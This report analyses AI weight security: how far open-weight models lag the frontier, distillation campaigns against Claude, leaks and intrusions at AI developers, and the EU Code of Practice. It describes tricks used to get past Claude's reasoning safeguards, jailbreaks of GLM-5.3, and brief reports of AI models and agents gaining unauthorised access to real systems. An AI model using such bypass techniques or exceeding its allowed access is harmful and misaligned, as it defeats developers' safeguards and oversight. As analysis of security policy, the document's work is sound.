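Estimates of open-weight models' lag are longer for cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai abroad). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give its score as 160 in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and two closed models from April scored 162 and 165. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

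The two estimates differ partly because hacking and general ability are different skills. On general ability, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, much closer to Raschka's figure. Closed models also made an unusually large jump in hacking in April 2026, which open-weight models had not fully matched by October. In July, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in a component of web browsers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases.

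Some open-weight developers deliberately limit their models' hacking ability. Moonshot measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and reduced this ability before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A model can therefore be close to the frontier in general but further behind in hacking.

The measured gap also depends on the dates chosen. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, after Barry's comparison. Raschka's gap was 64 days on that day and grew to 93 because a month passed without a better open-weight model. Barry also counted back from October, although GLM-5.3 had been available since at least mid-September. Counting from GLM-5.3's release would have made the cybersecurity gap roughly five months.

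Even within cybersecurity, the measured gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short, separate tasks but nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months, so the lag seems to be shrinking.

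Older comparisons disagree even more. Raschka places Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis, averaging four tests, describes the same model as finally catching up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model. A developer deciding how much to spend on security could therefore find a respectable source for a lag of about two months or of more than a year.

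### How distillation works and what it transfers

To distil a model, a company starts with a weaker model of its own, called the student, and a large collection of tasks. It sends the tasks to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains the student to reproduce those answers word by word, adjusting the student's weights whenever its prediction differs from the teacher's answer. After enough examples, the student also handles new tasks more like the teacher. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

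The most valuable material is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, because it shows the student model the steps as well as the solution. Anthropic therefore keeps the full trace on its own servers and sends the customer a code that refers to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Moonshot and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, got around this. They saved the code, opened a new session and prompted Anthropic's model, Claude, to turn it back into the trace. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. Yet another tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

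Training on a frontier model's saved answers can improve a model beyond the subjects those answers cover, because better reasoning helps with almost every task. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation from a frontier model could help the student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either, and the frontier model's safeguards did not transfer. In this respect, a distilled model resembles a stolen one whose new owner has removed the safeguards.

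But a distilled student model still only imitates its teacher. It keeps its own architecture and most of its own background knowledge, and it learns only from the tasks its developer sends to the teacher. The developer also needs chips, data and engineers to build a good student, whereas someone who steals the weights doesn't need to train a model.

Controls on access to the weights do little to prevent distillation, because it uses ordinary answers that the developer deliberately sends to customers. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens and each token four bytes, 150 million answers would come to about 600 gigabytes of text, more than half the size of a 1-terabyte weight file.

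### The campaigns reported in September 2026

The figure of 150 million is realistic. In its September report, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to each company and the daily averages calculated from those totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
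|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Anthropic calls the Alibaba campaign the largest it has measured. At its peak, the operators sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, and a fixed prompt in each request made Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another.

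The totals overstate how much training material the companies obtained. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own, so part of their traffic served those customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic can reliably count requests on its own servers, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to them.

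The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They advised American developers to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful.

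The agencies are in a good position to know who was behind the accounts, but their public evidence doesn't establish how much distillation contributed to the finished models. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the original versions of both. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, even though OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to use.

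The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, only 37 days after Fable 5 became publicly available. Data from Fable could have improved the last stages of K3's training but could hardly have been the basis of the whole model. Anthropic says most of Moonshot's requests went to its Opus models.

Moonshot denies that K3 was a copy. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports that a company representative attributed its progress to original changes in architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, which counts against the idea that Chinese developers depend entirely on distillation.

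This is fair evidence that Moonshot has real expertise, but distillation could still have contributed a lot. Moonshot could have kept using answers it had collected earlier, and some new requests probably still got through. Chinese developers had also released little of note for two months after the defences improved. Some observers took this as a sign that they had relied on American models, but two months is too short to tell whether they had lost a source of data or were in an ordinary gap between releases.

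### Algorithmic insights as a third route

A competitor can also catch up by learning how the leader trains its models. RAND's report on algorithmic insights covers new architectures, better data selection, and techniques that improve a model after its main training. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a roughly threefold efficiency gain each year. At that rate, a company whose methods are six months ahead gets about 1.7 times as much out of the same chips.

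Methods may matter even more now. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, but he considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Anthropic treats its methods as worth guarding. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it gave METR's reviewers confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then removed from the published version most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, because the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

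Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that developers who expect their know-how to leak anyway shouldn't conclude that guarding the weights is pointless. One reason is that methods lose their value at very different speeds. Some give an advantage for only weeks, because rivals soon find them independently or infer them from a model's behaviour, while others stay valuable for years. A company therefore can't assume that all its secrets will soon be common knowledge.

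Protecting weights also matters because someone who has them can work out some of the methods that produced them. RAND therefore treats strong weight security as one part of protecting insights, alongside further measures. A developer that gives up on protecting its weights because its insights are hard to guard makes those insights easier to steal.

### What stolen weights add

A thief with the weights immediately has the exact abilities of the original model and can run it without the developer seeing how it is used. The thief can also distil the model without the obstacles that Moonshot and Alibaba had to get around, by reading every reasoning trace in full and generating as many examples as the available chips allow. Theft would therefore also be useful to a company that intends to build its own model.

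Distillation depends on access to a model, which a developer can restrict without new buildings or chips. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results too poor. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which were not available to the general public.

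These cases suggest that refusing to answer, or not selling a model widely, works better against distillation than banning accounts. They also mean that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier isn't fixed. If distillation helps Chinese developers as much as the American agencies claim, restricting it should lengthen the lag and make stealing weights more attractive, as Anthropic expects. A developer that improves its defenses against distillation but not its weight security may lead its most capable opponents to try theft instead.

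A delay of a few months can also be worth a lot to the public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. By September, attackers could download GLM-5.3, which, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

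If attackers had stolen Mythos Preview in April, they would have had the same abilities before most of those repairs could begin. Protection was still useful in this case despite open-weight models, because defenders had urgent work to do during the delay. It would help much less against a danger that nobody can do much about in five months.

A short lead can keep its commercial value for a developer because each new model renews it. The AI newsletter Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so many customers pay for them even as open-weight models improve. A company that sells the best model for three months and then replaces it with a better one can stay ahead indefinitely. Discounting the value of protection because each model leads for only three months leaves out the fact that the same secure site also protects the next model.

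### The value of a theft in months

If someone who fails to steal a model's weights would use the best open-weight model instead, theft only gives them an advantage until an equally good open-weight model appears. The argument that open-weight releases make protection less valuable is therefore stronger when that time is short.

Stealing the weights of a model already on sale gives the thief a head start over everyone who waits for an open-weight equivalent. That head start is the open-weight lag (the time from when a company first sells a model to when an open-weight equivalent appears) minus the time since the model's release. If the lag is three months, a thief who steals the weights on release day gains three months, and one who steals them two months later gains only one. A thief who steals an unreleased model also gains the time until some company sells an equivalent, because the lag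 starts only then.

The table uses Raschka's lag of about three months for general ability and 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range, for cybersecurity. The figure of four months before release is an assumption.

| Time of the theft | Gain in general ability | Gain in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Four months before an equivalent is on sale | 7 months | 10.5 months |
| Day of release | 3 months | 6.5 months |
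| Two months after release | 1 month | 4.5 months |
| Four months after release | None | 2.5 months |

A thief who needs a month to get the model running would gain a month less in each case. The figures also leave out any harm to the public and the thief's freedom from monitoring, which an open-weight model offers too.

These differences can change whether a control is worthwhile. In the earlier break-even calculation, controls that slow research by 10% must cut the yearly chance of theft by 40 percentage points if a theft is worth three months. The required cut falls to 17 points if a theft is worth seven months, and to 11 points if it is worth 10.5 months.

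Anthropic's "Model 2" is a real example of an unreleased model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Staff noticed a improvement on many internal tasks, but it was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. How many months of progress this represented isn't public. But no outsider could buy access to Model 2 to distil it, and every published estimate of the open-weight lag leaves out such models. Raschka himself notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything.

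Mythos Preview is an example from cybersecurity. Anthropic announced it in April, and in late October the best open-weight model still scored five points lower on Epoch AI's index. Someone who stole the weights in April would have been more than six months ahead of people who waited for a free equivalent.

Each month of lead may also become more valuable. If a developer's models double the speed of its research, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead did before. The argument for discounting the value of protection is therefore strongest for an ageing public model with ordinary abilities and weakest for a new internal model that can do AI research. A developer can keep its newest weights in its most secure facility and move them somewhere cheaper once similar models are free to download. It still has to build the secure facility, but that facility can be smaller.

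### Developers that publish their weights

A company that plans to publish a model's weights needs to keep them secret only until then. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Someone who stole the weights on the first day would have had them 12 days early. Even if the company had finished training two months before the launch, a thief would have gained less than three months. None of the measures in SL4 would make commercial sense for such a model.

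Moonshot earns money by running the model for customers rather than by being the only company that has it. It charged $10 per million tokens of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If customers can switch to a cheap model that is nearly as good, a developer that keeps its weights private earns less from each month of its lead and has less reason to pay to protect that lead.

Developers that publish their weights still have some reasons for security. Moonshot has training methods that its competitors would like to know. It isn't known whether Moonshot kept a version of K3.1 Pro from before it reduced the model's ability to write exploits, but if it did, those weights would be worth more to a criminal than the published ones. An intruder could also tamper with a model before release, and everyone who downloaded it would then get the altered copy.

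Companies that release their model weights openly have little reason to build strong protection or press suppliers for it, so fewer customers share the cost of developing secure chips. Their incentives could change quickly if they decided to keep their best models private, but they would then have to protect those models with the security they had built while giving their weights away.

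## Whether leaks and thefts led rival developers to tighten security

There is little public sign that leaks and thefts at one developer have led others to guard their model weights better. No developer seems to have publicly given a rival's leak or theft as a reason to do so, and victims have usually dealt with the particular person or weakness involved. A break-in could warn rivals that they may be next and show them which weaknesses to repair, but most of the known incidents involved something other than weights, and rivals heard about some of them more than a year late.

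### Two leaks of weights, but no confirmed theft

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and that still seems to be true a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI both had security incidents in 2026, but each said that, as far as it knew, nobody had taken weights. Both statements come from the companies themselves, which might not have noticed a careful theft.

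However, weights have leaked without a break-in after a developer shared them with outsiders. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but it could not recall those that people had already downloaded. Meta did not respond by keeping its next model more secret. In July it published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, though the leak may have had little to do with that decision.

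The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu online. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak but not recover the file. Mensch suggested that the user credit Mistral but did not demand that they remove the model.

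Both leaks showed that a contract does not keep weights secret once another organisation has them. A developer that never sent its weights to customers or researchers could reasonably decide that neither leak exposed a flaw in its own defences, but the lesson still applies if it runs its best models in a cloud provider's data centres.

### Eight incidents and what followed

The table covers the best-documented leaks, thefts and intrusions at AI developers. The last column lists notable changes at rivals in the six months after each incident became public, because rivals can't react to something they haven't heard about. It includes changes even where nothing connects them to the incident.

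| Incident | What was at stake | How it became public | What the victim changed | What rivals publicly changed within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights that Meta had shared with researchers | Download link, about a week after Meta began sharing | Asked websites to remove copies, then published the next version | Several rivals promised the White House in July to protect unreleased weights |
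| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Details of staff discussions about technology | Press report in July 2024, more than a year later | No change announced at the time | Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024 |
| Mistral's older model, January 2024 | Weights that Mistral had shared with a customer | Online post, confirmed by Mistral within days | None known | 16 developers promised safety frameworks at Seoul in May |
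| Google trade secrets, 2022–2023 | More than 500 files, largely on AI chips and data centres | Indictment in March 2024, almost two years after the copying began | Reported the engineer to the authorities; no new controls known | The same Seoul promises; OpenAI described the security of its research computers in June |
| xAI, July 2025 | Allegedly, confidential files about its Grok models | Lawsuit in August 2025, about a month later | Sued the engineer; no new controls known | Anthropic turned its promise about state attackers into a recommendation in February 2026 |
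| Contractors at Anthropic's vendors, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | Press report in April; Anthropic's fuller account in August | Closed the route on the day it learned of it | OpenAI strengthened its weight protection in August because of its own model, Astra |
| Recording device at OpenAI, September 2026 | Conversations in an executive meeting room | Criminal complaint, 13 days after OpenAI found the device | Dismissed the engineer and added a camera | None known by early December |
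| Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, 2026 | Some customer contact and account details | Reports in October; the delay is unclear | None known | None known by early December |

None of the changes in the last column has a known link to the incident beside it, and some clearly have other causes. Anthropic weakened its promise about state attackers within six months of xAI's lawsuit, but the lawsuit is not a plausible reason for that change. The Seoul promises followed both the Mistral leak and the Google indictment, so timing alone can't show whether either incident influenced them.

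Developers announce security changes often enough that one will commonly follow a rival's leak or theft by coincidence. If five rivals each announced one change a year, at unrelated times, a six-month period would include 2.5 announcements on average and have a 92% chance of including at least one. A change soon after an incident is therefore weak evidence of a reaction unless the company cites the incident as its reason or makes a change that closely fits it.

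The comparison can also miss reactions, because developers don't announce everything they do. A rival might have quietly checked who could download its weights the day after it heard about the LLaMA leak. The sample is also small, since only six of the eight incidents have been public for at least six months. Even if rivals reacted to 39% of such incidents, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of these six drew a reaction.

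### What the older cases could have taught rivals

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer information and OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

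OpenAI's decision not to disclose the breach may have been reasonable for a company protecting its customers, but it meant that a rival keeping similar discussions in a similar messaging system had no warning to check that system for more than a year. Even the newspaper report that revealed the breach gave few clues about how the hacker got in.

Much more detail is available about the Google case. A federal grand jury charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice announcement *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department accused him of moving files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. According to the indictment, he copied text into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped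 him avoid immediate detection.

A rival's security team could have repeated those steps on one of its own laptops the same day to see whether they set off an alarm. Some may have done so, but none seems to have announced a security change because of the case. Prosecutors later added charges, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The verdict came almost four years after the copying began, so it was more useful for deterring theft than for warning developers about a particular weakness.

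xAI's lawsuit concerned an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. The company alleged that he copied confidential files shortly before he resigned. If the allegation is true, other developers should watch what departing employees download. The suit also gave a prospective employer a legal reason to make sure that new staff don't bring a competitor's files with them, but that wouldn't make the employer's own weights any safer.

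### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI reacted quickly after finding a listening device in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. The room had no camera when somebody put it there. Footage from elsewhere in the building showed an engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no permission to use it.

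OpenAI used its own AI models to study the device and trace it to the engineer. It also installed a camera in the room, which later recorded him entering and checking behind the television, according to the FBI. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and the case became public four days later. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

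AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, states that the engineer was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company. According to a court filing, he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Such a tool can help an employee who is spying on the company find information quickly.

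The camera was a sensible fix, but it covers only one room. OpenAI began a much larger change at least a month before it found the recorder. In August, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Comparing OpenAI in July with OpenAI in November could therefore overstate the recorder's effect. A likelier cause of the change is OpenAI's announcement, also in August, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

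Earlier warnings apparently had less effect. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working.

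One of the staff's complaints was that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

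Staff were also worried about research documents on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and GitHub, a code-sharing site. These concerns persisted after the 2023 hacker had shown that internal conversations could leak, though OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work. If a break-in doesn't settle arguments about security at the company where it happened, a short news story about it will probably do even less to settle them at other companies.

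### OpenAI's restrictions after DeepSeek's rise

OpenAI tightened its security more broadly in 2025, apparently more because of a competitor's success than because of a break-in. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and had moved faster after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models.

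Besides restricting who could know about a project, OpenAI introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms and blocked internet connections from sensitive systems unless staff had approved them. It also increased security at its data centres and hired more security specialists. Of these measures, blocking connections by default is the most directly relevant to protecting weights.

None of these measures would do much against distillation. OpenAI may have used the occasion to address a wider fear of espionage. DeepSeek's model showed how quickly a foreign competitor could approach the frontier, which may have made OpenAI's unpublished methods look more valuable and the company a more likely target. This is an inference from the measures, since OpenAI didn't publicly explain why it chose each one.

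OpenAI had already started to improve its security before DeepSeek's release, so the release can explain the faster pace but not the whole programme. Because OpenAI was also the supposed victim of the distillation, its reaction is evidence that a company protects itself when it feels threatened, but offers little evidence of whether a company learns from attacks on others.

Other developers also increased their protection against spies. Constantin reports that OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security in August 2025. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council that year, whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

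Rivals may have copied some of these steps, but the steps could also be similar because all three companies were hiring from the same small group of experts, facing similar threats and building more valuable models. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, four months after DeepSeek's release, and its stated reason was what its new model might be able to do. It could well have activated them even without DeepSeek's release.

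### Contractors who used Anthropic's unreleased model

Rivals had a particularly good reason to react when outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model. They had gained access on the day Anthropic announced that it planned to offer the model to selected companies.

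One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group found Mythos Preview by using this person's login and details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating possible access through a vendor.

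*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a fuller account of what was probably the same incident. According to the report, contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers write and rate training examples, exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. This gave them an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The press accounts mention a contractor's login rather than a stolen key, so these may have been two separate incidents.

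Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Its quick response after the tip was therefore more impressive than its detection of the misuse. The contractors did not take any weights or reach customer data, and Anthropic could end their access by cancelling the key.

Anthropic's human feedback platforms gave roughly 50,000 people access to its models, and outside vendors were responsible for vetting these people. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks could not stop even the less capable of the two classes of would-be weapon makers it distinguishes. It thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026. A foreign intelligence service would presumably have found this at least as easy. Other developers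 also use outside workers to improve and test their models, so they could have a similar weakness.

The obvious checks were cheap and required no shielded building or new chip. A rival could search its data collection platforms for exposed keys, make sure that each contractor's key opened only the models needed for the contractor's task, and look through its records for unusual use. The cost of SL4 therefore can't explain rivals' silence, though some may have made these checks without telling anyone.

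Anthropic said it published its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Because such a report would have exposed a company to criticism, as Anthropic's did, a rival that found a serious problem would have had a strong incentive to fix it quietly. Outsiders could not have distinguished that rival from one that never looked.

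eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports another intrusion at Anthropic, in October, that also began with third-party software. Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had entered through the software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but denied that the agents had reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

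A rival could use this dispute to argue for or against tightening its own security. The intrusion shows how quickly AI agents can find a way into a company's ordinary business systems. But it could also show that Anthropic had successfully separated those systems from its weights, which might reassure a company with the same separation.

### Why rivals learn little from an incident

Late disclosure removes much of an incident's value as a warning. If a hacker exploits a flaw in common software, a rival needs to know within days, before the hacker tries it again. The OpenAI forum intrusion became public more than a year after it happened, when the software and many of the people with access had probably changed. Criminal investigations can also delay disclosure. Announcing that a device had been found would have warned the engineer at OpenAI before agents could identify and arrest him.

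Stock market rules may shorten some delays in disclosure. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and listed companies in the United States generally must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly be material. But the deadline doesn't apply if the company never notices the theft, and a smaller intrusion may not be material.

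How much detail becomes public depends on who describes the incident. Prosecutors have to explain what they think a suspect did, so court papers can be useful to a security team. Companies usually say which assets are safe but not how the intruder got in or which alarm failed, perhaps to protect an investigation or a supplier. Competitors therefore learn more about Ding's laptop than about the hacker who entered OpenAI's messaging system.

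What rivals can learn from an incident also depends on what was taken. Google lost information about chips and data centres, a hacker took details of conversations from OpenAI, and the contractors used a model without copying it. Rivals might respond by monitoring laptops more closely, keeping fewer documents on shared services or controlling API keys more strictly. But even a rival that responds sensibly to every known incident may make little progress towards SL4, because its weights could still be exposed to a technician in a partner's data centre.

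Managers can also believe that a loss elsewhere wouldn't hurt them much. In the New York Times article about OpenAI's forum, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. That view was defensible for the models of July 2024 and would have made expensive protection hard to justify, but it is much harder to defend for a model like Mythos Preview.

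A company may also think that its own controls would have prevented the incident. After the Mistral leak, a developer could point out that it didn't share files with early customers. After the recorder incident, it could check that its executive meeting rooms had cameras. Such comparisons are sometimes correct, but they cover only the route one person used. An intelligence service that finds one route closed will look for another, and no public case shows how a state would steal weights from a developer with good ordinary security.

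Developers sometimes learn from each other. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed its own past tests after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic could easily check for the same problem because it ran the same kind of test as OpenAI and had records it could search. A rival that hears only that somebody entered a messaging system has no similar place to start looking.

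Developers could also warn each other privately, without publishing the details. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. If one member has since told the others exactly how an intruder got in, they may have closed the same gap within days, and there would be no public record of the warning or the repair.

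## How laws and dangerous-capability findings have raised security

Laws and developers' own discoveries that a model is dangerous have had more effect on security than leaks at rival companies, which have rarely led to visible changes in how developers guard their weights. Laws in Europe and California now require developers to describe how they protect their weights. After worrying test results, developers have moved staff, delayed training and restricted access. By December 2026, however, neither the laws nor the discoveries had led to protection that could stop a state from stealing weights.

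### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing it that month and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

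Commitment 6 of the Code requires a developer to protect a model and the physical infrastructure around it from theft until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The developer must first set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors". It must also consider the current and expected abilities of its models.

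The Code does not mention states here. A company whose model can break into well-defended systems would find it hard to argue that it expects no attacks from foreign intelligence services. But the company sets its own security goal, and Commitment 6 does not require it to stop every attacker it expects.

An appendix lists the controls a developer should use to meet its goal. For unreleased weights, they include:

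- a register of every device and location that stores a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- strong encryption in storage and transit, and confidential computing "as appropriate"
- security reviews of every interface that can reach the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave through it
- background checks on people who could read or change the weights
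- frequent simulated attacks, and outside reviews if the company lacks the expertise

Most of these controls belong to RAND's SL3 or below, though confidential computing is in SL4. The appendix gives no figure for how fast data may leave or how many people may have access, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's own list of controls. A developer can also replace a listed control with another that serves the same purpose, and can phase the controls in as its models improve.

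An earlier draft of the Code apparently set a firmer minimum. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy based mainly on the third draft of March 2025, requires protection that meets "at least RAND SL3", and more for models that pose greater risks. METR also drew on companies' existing policies, so this is only indirect evidence of the draft's wording. The final Code cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance. Developers have to tell the EU's AI Office how far their measures align with such guidance, but don't have to reach any of RAND's levels.

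If the final wording had kept SL3 as a minimum, the security reviews reported in December 2026 would have given reason to ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic were breaking their commitments. Under the wording adopted, a company just below SL3 may still be meeting the goal it set itself.

The principles listed in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) could support either version. Measures should be specific enough for developers to know how to comply, but also easy to update and not excessively burdensome. A fixed RAND level is specific, but it would tie a European rule to a scale that an American institute offered only as a guide.

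### What the Code leaves out and what regulators see

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense for an old model that nobody would want to steal, but open-weight models were only about three months behind on general ability in December 2026, so the exemption could apply soon after a model's release. Commitment 6 also gives no test for comparing two models. This matters because open-weight models are further behind on hacking, so a model could be worse than an open-weight rival at most tasks but still better at hacking.

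The Code's greatest strength is that it gives a regulator security details the public can't see. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it normally has to give the AI Office a report that describes its Security Goal, its controls and how the controls meet the goal. Only national security law can justify redactions. The company must also include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. It must report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

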